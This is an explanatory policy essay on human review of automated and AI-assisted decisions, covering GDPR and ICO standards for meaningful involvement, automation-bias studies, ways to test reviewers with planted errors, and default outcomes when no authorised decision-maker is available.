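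The trial's evidence on race is weaker. Only 4% of the children were Black. The Allegheny summary reports a statistically significant reduction in hospitalisation disparities, but in the February 2026 version of the paper, the estimates of disparities in harm fall short of the usual threshold for significance.

Allegheny's review failed in a different way in late 2017. Calls rose while several screeners were on leave or had quit, and the remaining staff began sorting reports into "serious", "possibly serious" and "probably not serious" before running the tool or reading the full records. A week or two later, some of the "probably not serious" reports turned out to have high-risk scores. Hotline managers did not report the problem, and the county admits it was lucky to discover it. The county now tracks how long each report waits for a score and a decision.

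## Testing whether the review works

In late 2017, Allegheny's call screeners had the training, records and authority their work required, but their review broke down because too few of them were on duty. An organisation can often predict this kind of failure with simple arithmetic.

Suppose the insurer moves its tool to an OpenAI model. OpenAI's terms have no general exemption for approvals, so the insurer plans to have clinicians review all 1,200 recommendations a day. At six minutes a file, a clinician who spends 360 minutes a day on files can review 60, so the insurer needs 20 clinicians. If it hires four, they have 1.2 minutes for each case.

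Six minutes is also a short time to review a file. At 250 words a minute, a clinician can read 1,500 words, or three to four pages of a medical record. A team of 20 clinicians also has no spare capacity. If two are ill, the other 18 finish 1,080 files that day and 120 patients wait. The four clinicians may all have the right licence and written authority to overrule the tool, but they will seldom find a reason to do so in 72 seconds.

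### What "meaningful" means in law

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so regulators had to settle how much a person must do before a decision falls outside it. The EU's national data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, gave the first common answer in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018). According to Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person doing it must have the authority and competence to change the decision. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* explains that an organisation cannot escape the rule by having employees rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles. The UK's Information Commissioner's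 Office (ICO) added in 2019 that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a recommendation. In the ICO's summary, they must weigh it up, interpret it and take other factors into account.

Few court rulings address this point. The Dutch data protection authority based its guidance mostly on the European guidelines, academic research and its staff's experience, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The authority published the final version in July 2025. Reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

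The same authority has fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for making decisions about drivers without human involvement. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer reviews were too low, and permanently blocked those whose reviews stayed low. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Uber told reporters that people now take part in these decisions, according to Biçer (2026), in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*. The case gives little guidance on how good a human review must be, because the authority found that Uber's decisions had been fully automated.

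Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In its draft guidance of March 2026, the ICO expects a person to review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and to take the relevant data into account. That person needs the ability to influence the outcome, the authority to alter it, and enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because these requirements apply to every decision and unchecked decisions remain automated. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement. The organisation should also record how the person took part.

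The insurer can therefore use its weekly sample of ten denials to check how well its clinicians perform, but the sample cannot replace a clinician on each file. A solicitor supervising routine work in England may rely on samples because a human employee did the work.

The ICO has seen employers fall short of this standard. Most of those it questioned about automated recruitment tools believed that their hiring managers made the decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a typical case in which a tool rates candidates red, amber or green and gives the hiring manager each candidate's answers. She has been trained to review all the scores, but she reviews the green candidates and some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the same manager meaningfully reviewed other candidates.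 An employer in this position can either review every candidate meaningfully or accept that it is automating decisions and offer the legal safeguards, such as a way to contest the result.

The ICO has not finalised this guidance. Its *Technology*, a list of guidance in preparation, promised the final version for winter 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called it forthcoming on 13 November. The old guidance stays in place until the final version is published. Regulations that took effect on 12 May also require the ICO to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) predicts that the code will apply from 2027. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reports that courts will have to take the code into account, so it will carry more weight than the guidance.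 Guidance on AI agents is due in spring 2027, according to Malcolm's *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026). The ICO has cited human approval of an agent's high-risk actions as an emerging practice, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

An organisation setting up a review now should follow the March draft, but the ICO's criteria describe the conditions of a review and set no standard for its results. A clinician could meet all five criteria on every file and still miss most of the tool's mistakes.

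### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, compared 41 policies that required such oversight with the research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He also warned that the promise of oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable and shift the blame for its errors to front-line staff. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it, and to let the public examine that evidence.

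Most of the research Green could draw on predates language models, but newer trials support the same conclusion. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One randomly assigned group received sound advice throughout, while the other received deliberately wrong advice in three cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% interval 7 to 21).

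The trial is small, and doctors in practice can examine a patient and order tests. But it suggests that a course on the software may not be enough to meet the EU's training requirement. Doctors may not do better in practice, where the advice is wrong much less than half the time, because people get worse at spotting errors as errors become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for target objects in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

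Explanations do not reliably help reviewers catch a model's errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. Showing them which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce this drop, though many of these explanations should have looked wrong to a clinician. The FDA's exemption for software that lets a doctor review the basis of a recommendation depends on doctors noticing such flaws.

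The pattern also appears outside medicine. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. With no advice or neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them in up to 90% of cases. The participants were online volunteers rather than recruiters, and professionals who had to defend their choices might have resisted more.

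Small features of the task also affect whether reviewers catch errors. Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, randomly varied how 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in a data-entry task. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, and participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Many review screens similarly let a clinician accept the tool's denial with one click but require a paragraph to overturn it. The insurer should ask for a one-sentence reason either way, citing something in the patient's file.

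Some professionals resist bad advice. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see a risk score when deciding whether to impose cash bail. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that the judge did better than the score would have done alone. Allegheny's screeners, who could open the original records, also rejected many wrongly raised flags. The judge and the screeners had information besides the score, whereas the doctors in the Pakistani trial had only a written case and the AI's opinion of it.

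### When the AI does as well alone

Trials that include a third arm, in which the AI works with nobody's help, are awkward for supporters of mandatory review.

| Trial | Task | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* | 50 doctors diagnose written cases | 74% | 76% | About 16 points above doctors without AI |
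| Goh and colleagues (2025), *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* | 92 doctors decide how to treat patients | Baseline | 6.5 points above baseline | About the same as doctors with AI |
| Everett and colleagues (2025), *From Tool to Teammate* | 70 clinicians diagnose written cases | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |

Goh's first trial did not find a significant difference between doctors with and without AI. In Everett's trial, the AI scored higher than clinicians who used it, but the difference was not significant. Doctors working with AI did not clearly outscore the AI alone in any of the three trials. The two trials by Goh's team used GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed, so AI would probably do better on the same cases now.

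*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI by themselves, but adding a person usually lowered performance when the AI was better. Reviewers did not know which of the AI's answers to trust, so they overruled some good ones and accepted some bad ones.

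There are good reasons not to abolish review on this evidence. Somebody had already prepared the written cases by picking out the relevant symptoms and leaving out confusing details. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) tested what happens without that help. Language models that received the full text of ten medical scenarios named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The study also gave the scenarios to 1,298 members of the public, some of whom used a language model and had to describe the scenario to it in their own words. Those participants identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. A prior-authorisation tool works from whatever the doctor's office sent, which is often incomplete. The trials did not measure what clinicians do to fill those gaps, such as phoning the office for a missing scan.

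It also matters whether people review denials or approvals. Suppose 10 of the insurer's 92 recommended denials are wrong, and a clinician overturns three of those and, by mistake, four sound ones. Wrong decisions rise from 10 to 11, so by a simple measure of accuracy the review has failed. But the number of patients who lose care they needed falls from 10 to seven, and the four mistakes cost the insurer money. Laws like SB 1120, which require a person to sign off on denials but not approvals, therefore remain defensible even if the tool is better than the clinician. This argument doesn't extend to diagnoses or decisions to investigate families, where wrongly overruling the software in either direction can harm people.

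Legislators should keep mandatory review where it can only protect the affected person, or where the reviewer can get information that the AI lacks. For other decisions, they would do better to adopt Green's test and require the organisation to show that its reviewers improve the results. Reviewers who don't improve them may be more useful elsewhere. Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening is a model for reallocating reviewers' time. Software rated the risk of each mammogram, then two radiologists read the riskiest and one read the rest. This cut the reading work by 44% compared with having two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common than under standard double reading, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. Because a radiologist still read every image, the trial supports moving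 human attention towards the risky cases, but not removing people altogether.

### Time, overrides and agreement

An organisation can learn whether its own reviewers help, but each of the usual measures misleads when used alone.

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, because the software records when a reviewer opens and closes a file. It works best as a minimum, to catch reviews as short as the 1.2-second ones that ProPublica reported at Cigna. A longer time may mean that the reviewer read carefully or left the file open during a break. Averages also don't show how reviewers divide their time between cases. The four clinicians with 1.2 minutes a case might spend 30 seconds on each of the 1,108 recommended approvals, which takes 554 minutes. That leaves 886 minutes for the 92 denials, or 9.6 minutes each, which could be enough for a decent review. The manager in the ICO's example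 instead spent her time on the candidates the software already favoured. An organisation should therefore report the time separately for favourable and unfavourable recommendations.

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, is even less informative by itself. For example, two insurers might each handle 1,200 cases a day.

| | Insurer with a weak tool and weak review | Insurer with a good tool and good review |
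|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 60 | 18 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers correct | 18 | 18 |
| Override rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Wrong decisions that reach patients | 42 | 0 |

An auditor who saw only the override rate could not tell these insurers apart. Setting a target makes matters worse, because a clinician who must change 5% of recommendations will find harmless ones to change, such as by approving 12 therapy sessions instead of 10. The rate is more useful for comparison. If one clinician overturns 8% of similar files and her colleague overturns none, somebody should read a few files from each. A sudden fall in the rate after a software update is also worth checking, though the tool may simply have improved.

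Agreement between reviewers depends on the base rate, so it can be less rigorous than it appears. Suppose two clinicians examine the same 100 recommended denials and each upholds 90. If each had chosen the ten to overturn at random, they would still agree on about 82. If they actually agree on 86, that is only four of the 18 points between chance and perfect agreement. Statisticians express this as Cohen's kappa, here 4/18, or 0.22, which is usually considered weak. Each clinician overturned ten denials, but only three of them were the same.

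High agreement can be just as misleading if both clinicians saw the tool's recommendation, because both may just be following it. The second reviewer should see neither the recommendation nor the first opinion. Some disagreement will remain, since competent surgeons differ about spinal fusion. The insurer should have a third specialist review the disputed files to find out whether a reviewer missed a fact or the criteria are vague.

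### Reversals on appeal

Appeals bring in evidence from outside the organisation, which the other measures lack, but at the national rates they leave 81 of the insurer's 92 daily denials unexamined. If each of the 9 daily reversals corrected a mistake, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 10%, if all the unexamined denials were right, to 98%, if they were all wrong, and appeals alone cannot narrow that range.

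The number of reversals can also fall when reviews haven't improved. If the insurer makes the appeal form longer, fewer patients will finish it and fewer denials will be reversed. The insurer should therefore track the appeal rate alongside the reversal rate, and record the cause of each reversal so that it can exclude those caused only by a missing document. Its weekly sample should include denials that nobody appealed, because that is the only way to estimate how many of the 81 were wrong.

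### Planted errors

The most direct test is to give reviewers cases in which the AI's recommendation is known to be wrong and count how many errors they catch. Airports routinely test screeners in a similar way. X-ray software adds images of weapons to pictures of real bags, and undercover testers carry banned objects through checkpoints. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners were trained, authorised and present, and no other measure had shown the problem as clearly.

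Suppose the insurer plants 40 wrong recommendations among a month's files and its clinicians catch 12, a detection rate of 30%. With so few planted errors, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 18% to 45%. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, it makes 60 mistakes a day. Reviewers who catch 30% of them remove 18 and leave 42, so the error rate falls only from 5% to 3.5%. Across the interval, 33 to 49 mistakes a day would still get through.

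At six minutes per file, the insurer needs 20 clinicians to correct those 18 mistakes a day, fewer than one per clinician. A better model that was wrong in 3.5% of cases would achieve as much without reviewers. Any legal duty to review would still apply, but the insurer should consider this comparison when dividing its budget between clinicians and testing the tool.

The 3.5% figure also holds only if reviewers never change a correct recommendation. On the same day, the tool gets 1,140 cases right. If the clinicians wrongly change 1% of those, they add about 11 mistakes, and the error rate is 4.5%. If they wrongly change 1.6%, they add 18 mistakes, as many as they caught. The test must therefore include files whose recommendation is known to be correct, and the insurer must count how many of those the clinicians change.

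The result depends heavily on how the insurer plants the errors. If the wrong files are obvious, such as a pregnancy scan for an 80-year-old man, the detection rate will overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. Denials that the insurer has already reversed on appeal are a better source, because the tool produced them in actual use and clinicians missed them. The insurer should remove the patients' names and avoid giving a file to the clinician who first signed it. It should also add files where the tool wrongly recommended approval.

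Planted files should also be rare. If one file in five is wrong, reviewers will become suspicious and perform better than on an ordinary day, as Wolfe's experiment suggests. Forty planted files among a month's 24,000 are about one in 600. The insurer should tell its clinicians that tests happen, but not when, and the software must block every planted letter from being sent. A separate person should keep the list of planted files and check at the end of each day that no patient's record has changed.

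Forty planted errors are enough to show that a review is poor, but not enough to rank the reviewers. Each of the four clinicians gets only ten, so one who catches five may just have been luckier than one who catches two. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many planted errors, or 160.

The insurer should decide before the test what result would make it act, because managers who have already seen a score of 30% may find reasons to accept it. It can then use the same method to choose a remedy. Suppose it randomly assigns each of the clinicians' files a six- or fifteen-minute limit and plants 40 errors in each group. If the clinicians catch 12 errors in the short reviews and 22 in the long ones, the gap is 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 46. More time probably helps, so the insurer has a reason to hire more clinicians or send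 them fewer files. If the catch rates are the same, it should instead change the screen, the information in the file or the tool.

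## What happens to a case when nobody authorised can decide it

Planting errors in case files tests how well clinicians judge the files they open, but it doesn't cover files that nobody qualified opens. For example, an insurer's AI tool might recommend against a cancer drug on a Friday evening, after the insurer's only cancer specialist has gone home. A sensible default outcome depends on why nobody authorised is available and who suffers while the case waits.

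### Five ways authority can be missing

The specialist who has gone home can't be reached, but she still has the power to decide, and the insurer knows when she will be back. If the request arrived at 6 pm on Friday and she starts work at 9 am on Monday, the wait is 63 hours. A deputy on call would shorten it. Sometimes the law passes a duty to whoever is present. Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must first tell the system's provider. If it can't reach the provider, the provider's duty to report to the authorities appears to fall on the deployer.

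A vacant post is worse, because nobody knows how long the wait will last. From January 2017 to March 2022, the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, had too few members to decide cases, and about 3,800 piled up. The National Labor Relations Board kept working when it was down to two members, who decided nearly 600 cases and spared workers and employers a long wait. But in New Process Steel v. NLRB (2010), the Supreme Court held that the board needed at least three members to use its powers, so the two had no authority to decide those cases.

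Sometimes the person on duty is not allowed to decide a case. A clerk may lack the competence and the licence, and even a fully qualified person can have a conflict of interest. In Medicare Advantage, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Timeframes and responsibility for reconsiderations* bars anyone who took part in a plan's first decision from deciding the appeal. If an insurer's only cancer specialist refuses a drug on Monday and the patient appeals on Tuesday, the insurer has nobody who can hear the appeal, even though the specialist is available.

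Two people can claim the same power. When the director of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau resigned in November 2017, his deputy and President Trump's budget director, Mick Mulvaney, both claimed to be acting director. The Bureau's general counsel told staff to follow Mulvaney, and a judge declined to remove him. Relatives with equal authority can also disagree. Under the Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act of 1993, a model law that several American states adopted, a doctor who gets conflicting instructions from a patient's adult children follows the majority. If they are evenly split, the children and every relative ranked below them lose the power to decide, and the patient then has no surrogate to make medical decisions.

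Sometimes nobody had the authority in the first place. An unconscious man with no family has no surrogate until a court or a statute provides one, so waiting can help him. It can't help when the law prohibits the action outright. For example, Article 26 will bar police from using facial recognition on recorded footage for an untargeted search, and no judge can approve one. The right default for a prohibited action is refusal, because a hold would never end.

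### Comparing the default outcomes

The insurer could choose any of six defaults for its Friday request.

| Default | What happens to the request | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | It waits for the specialist until Monday | The patient |
| Refuse | It counts as denied, and the patient may appeal | The patient, who also has to start the appeal |
| Grant | The insurer pays for the drug | The insurer, and the patient if the drug is wrong for her |
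| Return to a manual process | A clinician decides without the tool, when one is free | The patient and everyone behind her in the queue |
| Pass upward | A more senior or outside clinician decides | The patient, for as long as the handover takes |
| Act now and seek approval afterwards | A nurse authorises the first dose and the specialist reviews it on Monday | The insurer or the patient, if the specialist disagrees |

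The effect of a hold depends on whether the patient is already receiving treatment. The Friday patient has no drug yet, so to her a hold feels like a denial. If the tool had instead recommended ending another patient's current therapy, a hold would keep the sessions going at the insurer's expense. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 2280* (2025) writes this kind of hold into law for appeals, so patients can keep their coverage until the appeal ends.

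Returning to a manual process helps when somebody can still decide the case but nobody may use the software or nobody can interpret its output. For example, under the EU's regulation on ETIAS, a travel authorisation for visitors who need no visa, software may grant the authorisation if its checks find no match, and staff must process all other applications by hand. A manual process would not help the Friday patient, because the insurer needs its specialist with or without the tool.

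A compromise between holding a request and granting it is to grant a small part of it now. Under US federal law, a state Medicaid programme that requires prior authorisation for drugs must respond within 24 hours and must let pharmacies dispense at least a 72-hour supply in an emergency. The state may pay for three days of a drug that it later refuses, but the patient has the drug while waiting for a decision.

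### When an insurer misses its deadline

If the Friday patient belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, the insurer cannot hold her request for long. Since January 2026, plans have had to decide urgent requests for medical items and services within 72 hours and other requests within seven calendar days (CMS, 2026). For drugs covered by Medicare Part B, which include most infused cancer drugs, the limit is 72 hours with no extension, or 24 hours if the request is urgent. If an urgent drug request arrives at 6 pm on Friday, the plan must therefore decide it by 6 pm on Saturday, 39 hours before the specialist returns.

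If the plan sends no decision in time, that counts as a denial and the patient may appeal, according to the copy of the regulation on FindLaw. That copy dates from January 2025 and still has the old 14-day limit for operations and other services. The same rule applies to plans that combine Medicare and Medicaid. The patient gets no denial letter, so she has to work out for herself that her request counts as denied and that she can appeal. In KFF's 2024 data, only about one denial in nine led to an appeal, even though most patients presumably had a letter explaining how to appeal.

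She has better protection if the plan is late again. If it misses the deadline for deciding her appeal, the law treats this as upholding the denial, and the plan must send her file to an independent reviewer even if she doesn't ask. Since 1 May 2026 this reviewer has been a contractor, C2C Innovative Solutions, according to CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*. Under C2C's *Part C QIC Reconsideration Procedures Manual* (2026), its own staff decide questions of coverage, and board-certified physicians decide whether care is medically necessary. C2C does not delay its review for documents that a plan sends late. Missing medical records generally weaken the plan's case, because the plan has to show that the patient isn't entitled to the care.

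Even so, the waits at each stage add up. The table gives the longest wait for an operation if the plan misses both its deadlines, C2C uses all its time and then reverses the denial, and the patient appeals as soon as she can.

| Stage | Urgent request | Standard request |
|---|---|---|
| Plan's first decision | 3 days | 7 days |
| Plan's decision on appeal | 3 days | 30 days |
| Sending the file to C2C | 1 day | Included above |
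| C2C's decision | 3 days | 30 days |
| Plan authorises the operation | 3 days | 3 days |
| Total | 13 days | 70 days |

The plan and C2C can take up to 14 extra days for each decision in some circumstances. If all three decisions are extended, the standard request could take 112 days.

Under a North Dakota law in force since 1 January 2026, only a licensed physician or pharmacist who has experience of treating the condition may refuse a request for care. Once the insurer has the necessary information, it has seven calendar days to decide, or 72 hours for urgent care. If it fails to meet the "deadlines and other requirements", the law treats the care as authorised, which lawyers call a "deemed approved" rule. A chart from NAIC, the association of American insurance regulators, lists a similar measure in Hawaii, HB 954, with a 48-hour limit, but it may not have become law.

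The North Dakota law never mentions AI, but Government Technology's *North Dakota Law Expected to Curb AI Influence in Health Care* presents it as a check on algorithms, and it probably is one. If software issued a denial without a physician or pharmacist, it would break one of the "other requirements", so the patient could argue that the insurer had approved her care.

Under this rule, the clock starts only when the insurer has all the information it needs, which gives a slow insurer a reason to ask for more. A patient whose approval comes from a missed deadline has no document to prove it, and a hospital may hesitate to schedule a $60,000 operation without one. The law also does not cover Medicaid or the state employees' health plan.

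Suppose a clinician falls ill and the insurer misses the deadline on ten recommended denials, one of them wrong. Under North Dakota's rule, all ten patients get their treatment, and the insurer pays for nine unnecessary treatments. Under Medicare's rule, none gets treatment without an appeal, and at the 2024 rate about one would appeal. North Dakota's rule is better for prior authorisation. The insurer decides how many clinicians it employs, so it should pay when it has too few. The patient's own doctor has also already judged that she needs the care. Medicare could get part of the benefit by sending missed first decisions straight to C2C, as it already does with missed appeals.

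Automatic approval is a bad default when no qualified person supports the request and strangers bear the risk. An American gun dealer may complete a sale if the FBI has not finished the buyer's background check within three business days. In April 2015 a dealer in South Carolina sold Dylann Roof a pistol under this rule, and in June Roof killed nine people at a church in Charleston. The FBI later acknowledged that a complete check would have stopped the sale.

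### Acting first and seeking approval afterwards

Police officers in an urgent case cannot always wait for a judge, and Article 26 of the AI Act lets them start some searches before they have authorisation. The rule covers software that identifies people from recorded footage, for example when officers search a week of railway-station recordings for a man they suspect of robbery. Officers must request authorisation without undue delay and within 48 hours, either from a judge or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions the courts can review. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to the search. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. These duties start with the other high-risk rules in December 2027.

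Article 5, on live facial recognition in public places, has applied since February 2025 and is stricter. Police may use the technology only for listed purposes, such as finding an abducted child or preventing a terrorist attack, and only where national law allows it. In an urgent case they may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the data and results.

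Both time limits apply to the request, so a judge who takes a week to answer may leave a search running for a week. Deletion also comes too late for someone officers have already arrested, although the Act forbids police to base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the software's output. If the police were wrong to start the search, the person they were looking for bears most of the harm. An organisation that copies this pattern should also set a deadline for the answer, and end the action automatically if no answer arrives by then.

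### Patients with no surrogate

American doctors can generally treat an unconscious patient in an emergency because the law presumes he would consent. It is harder to know what to do when a doctor using an AI tool recommends surgery for a stable patient who cannot decide for himself and has no family.

Under New York's Family Health Care Decisions Act of 2010, when a patient can't decide and has no one to decide for them, the attending doctor may decide on routine treatment alone, but a second doctor must independently agree to major treatment. Doctors generally need a court's approval to withdraw life support, unless two of them find that the patient will die imminently whatever they do. In England and Wales, a hospital that plans serious treatment for such a patient must first arrange an independent advocate, unless the treatment is urgent. The advocate reports on what the patient would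 probably want but doesn't make the decision.

The US rule on experimental drugs and devices allows emergency action with later review. A doctor may use one without consent if the patient's life is in danger, the patient cannot communicate, there is no time to reach a legal representative, and no accepted treatment offers as good a chance of survival. The doctor and a physician from outside the study must certify in writing beforehand that these conditions are met. If there is no time to get the outside physician's opinion first, that physician must give it within five working days.

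A hospital shouldn't count an AI tool as the second doctor under any of these rules. The second doctor should also form her own view before she sees the tool's recommendation.

### Equipment that loses its supervisor

A robot arm or a drug pump can hurt someone before anyone can find a supervisor. For hardware that carries out a model's output without human approval and could injure people, Anthropic's usage policy requires that a qualified person be able to observe the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Limits on speed, force or dose must come from the equipment itself or from a controller that does not depend on the model, so a bad command cannot exceed them.

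The safe state depends on the machine. A press can simply stop, but a drone that cuts its motors may fall on somebody, so it should land. If a patient needs a continuous infusion to maintain blood pressure, stopping the pump could be fatal within minutes. The safe state for that pump is probably to keep delivering the last dose a clinician approved and sound an alarm.

Anthropic's two triggers do not cover a supervisor who falls asleep or walks away. Railways have long handled this problem with a dead man's handle, which applies a train's brakes when the driver lets go. A customer who connects Claude to dangerous equipment should add something similar, because the customer breaks the policy anyway once nobody can watch the machine and stop it.

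### When to hold and when to act

Where no rule sets the default, a short calculation can help an organisation choose one. Suppose the recommendation is to do something for a person, such as starting a drug. Let *p* be the chance that the recommendation is right, *H* the harm of carrying it out if it is wrong, *D* the harm of each hour's delay if it is right, and *T* the number of hours until someone authorised can decide.

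Acting at once goes wrong with probability 1 − *p* and then costs *H*, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*)*H*. Holding costs nothing if the recommendation was wrong, because the authorised person rejects it. If the recommendation was right, the patient loses *T* hours at a cost of *D* each, so the expected harm of holding is *pDT*. Holding is therefore better when

(1 − *p*)*H* > *pDT*

Suppose *p* is 0.95, *H* is 100 and *D* is 1. Acting has an expected harm of 0.05 × 100 = 5. A four-hour hold has an expected harm of 0.95 × 4 = 3.8, so the organisation should hold. An eight-hour hold has an expected harm of 7.6, so acting is better. Acting and holding have equal expected harm at 5 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3 hours.

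| Chance that the recommendation is right | Longest hold worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 80% | 25 hours |
| 90% | 11.1 hours |
| 95% | 5.3 hours |
| 99% | 1 hour |

The table shows that the justified wait depends heavily on *p*, and a provider's accuracy figure is usually an average. A tool that is right in 95% of all cases might be right in only 80% of rare cancers, which would justify waiting nearly five times as long in those cases.

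Often nobody knows *T*. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the specialist returns a call within an hour, and otherwise she is away for 60 hours. The organisation can wait one hour and then act if she hasn't called. The expected harm is 0.95 from the hour's delay, plus a 20% chance of the expected harm of 5 from acting without her. That makes 1.95 in total, compared with 5 for acting immediately. A calculation using only the average wait of 12.8 hours leaves out this option and seems to favour acting at once. A hold should therefore have a time limit, and somebody should redo the calculation when it runs out.

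The formula assumes that the authorised person always decides correctly. If she catches only 30% of wrong recommendations, as in the insurer's hypothetical test, the benefit of waiting for her falls from 5 to 1.5, and even a two-hour hold is too long. The formula also assumes that harm grows evenly with time. A stroke does much of its damage in the first hours, while delaying a court filing does no harm until the deadline passes, and then it may lose the whole case.

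The same person should bear both *H* and *D*. If a hold delays one patient and a wrong action would injure another, adding up the numbers hides the question of who should bear the risk. The formula also treats a wrong action as final. If the organisation can reverse the action on Monday, *H* is only the harm done by then, which favours acting.

The wait, *T*, depends partly on the organisation's choices. If an insurer has no specialist working at weekends, a two-hour wait becomes 63 hours, and the calculation favours acting without the specialist. If nobody ever fills a vacant post, *T* has no limit and the calculation always favours acting. A patient who needs a decision tonight still faces the actual wait, but an insurer should not be able to use its own failure to staff the role as grounds for a permanent exemption from review.

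A recommendation to refuse needs a different calculation, because delaying a justified refusal does almost no harm. The delay harms the patient only if the tool was wrong. If one recommended denial in ten is wrong, and each hour without a needed drug again counts as 1 unit of harm, the 63-hour wait has an expected harm of 0.1 × 63 = 6.3. Granting the request avoids that harm but wastes money, or exposes the patient to an unsuitable drug, in the other nine cases. It is the better choice if the harm in each of those cases is below 7. Granting three days' supply of a tablet might meet that condition when granting a full course would not.

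These calculations cannot give anyone a power that the law withholds. In California, neither the clerk nor the software may refuse the Friday patient's request. A nurse on the plan's reviewing staff may still approve care, so if the drug comes as tablets, she could approve three days' supply that evening. She should leave the rest of the request open for the specialist, because cutting a 30-day request to three days would modify it, and SB 1120 lets only a competent clinician do that.

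Sometimes the law bars the only useful action and waiting would do more harm. The remedy is emergency authority, which the organisation has to grant before the emergency. A hospital pharmacist who isn't authorised to change a dose at 3 am can't change it just because she can calculate the right one. Where state law permits, a physician can authorise her beforehand in a standing order that names the drug, the most she may adjust the dose and the hour by which the physician must review the change.

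## Stopping a system that lacks approval or review

A standing order lets a pharmacist adjust one patient's dose for one night. A system that nobody has properly approved can do more damage, because it keeps producing recommendations while officials look for a reviewer. The fictional insurer's tool would produce 1,200 a day. In April 2025 the US government gave its agencies a year to review their high-impact AI or stop using it.

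### The American rule, step by step

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set a deadline of 3 April 2026 for its minimum practices, which cover AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that affect rights or safety. For example, if a veterans' hospital wants software that marks suspicious areas in breast scans, staff must test it before launch in a way that reflects real use. If the vendor keeps the code secret, staff can run the software on scans with a known diagnosis and check its answers.

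They then write an impact assessment, which covers the software's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a schedule for reassessing it. A colleague who took no part in developing the software reads the assessment and notes any gaps. The hospital must file her comments and share them with the official who signs to accept the risk.

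The official may sign despite a highly critical comment, but cannot claim later that nobody raised the problem. OMB wants officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept these risks and encourages agencies to choose people accountable for the results of the work. Such an official understands the work, but may also have requested the software.

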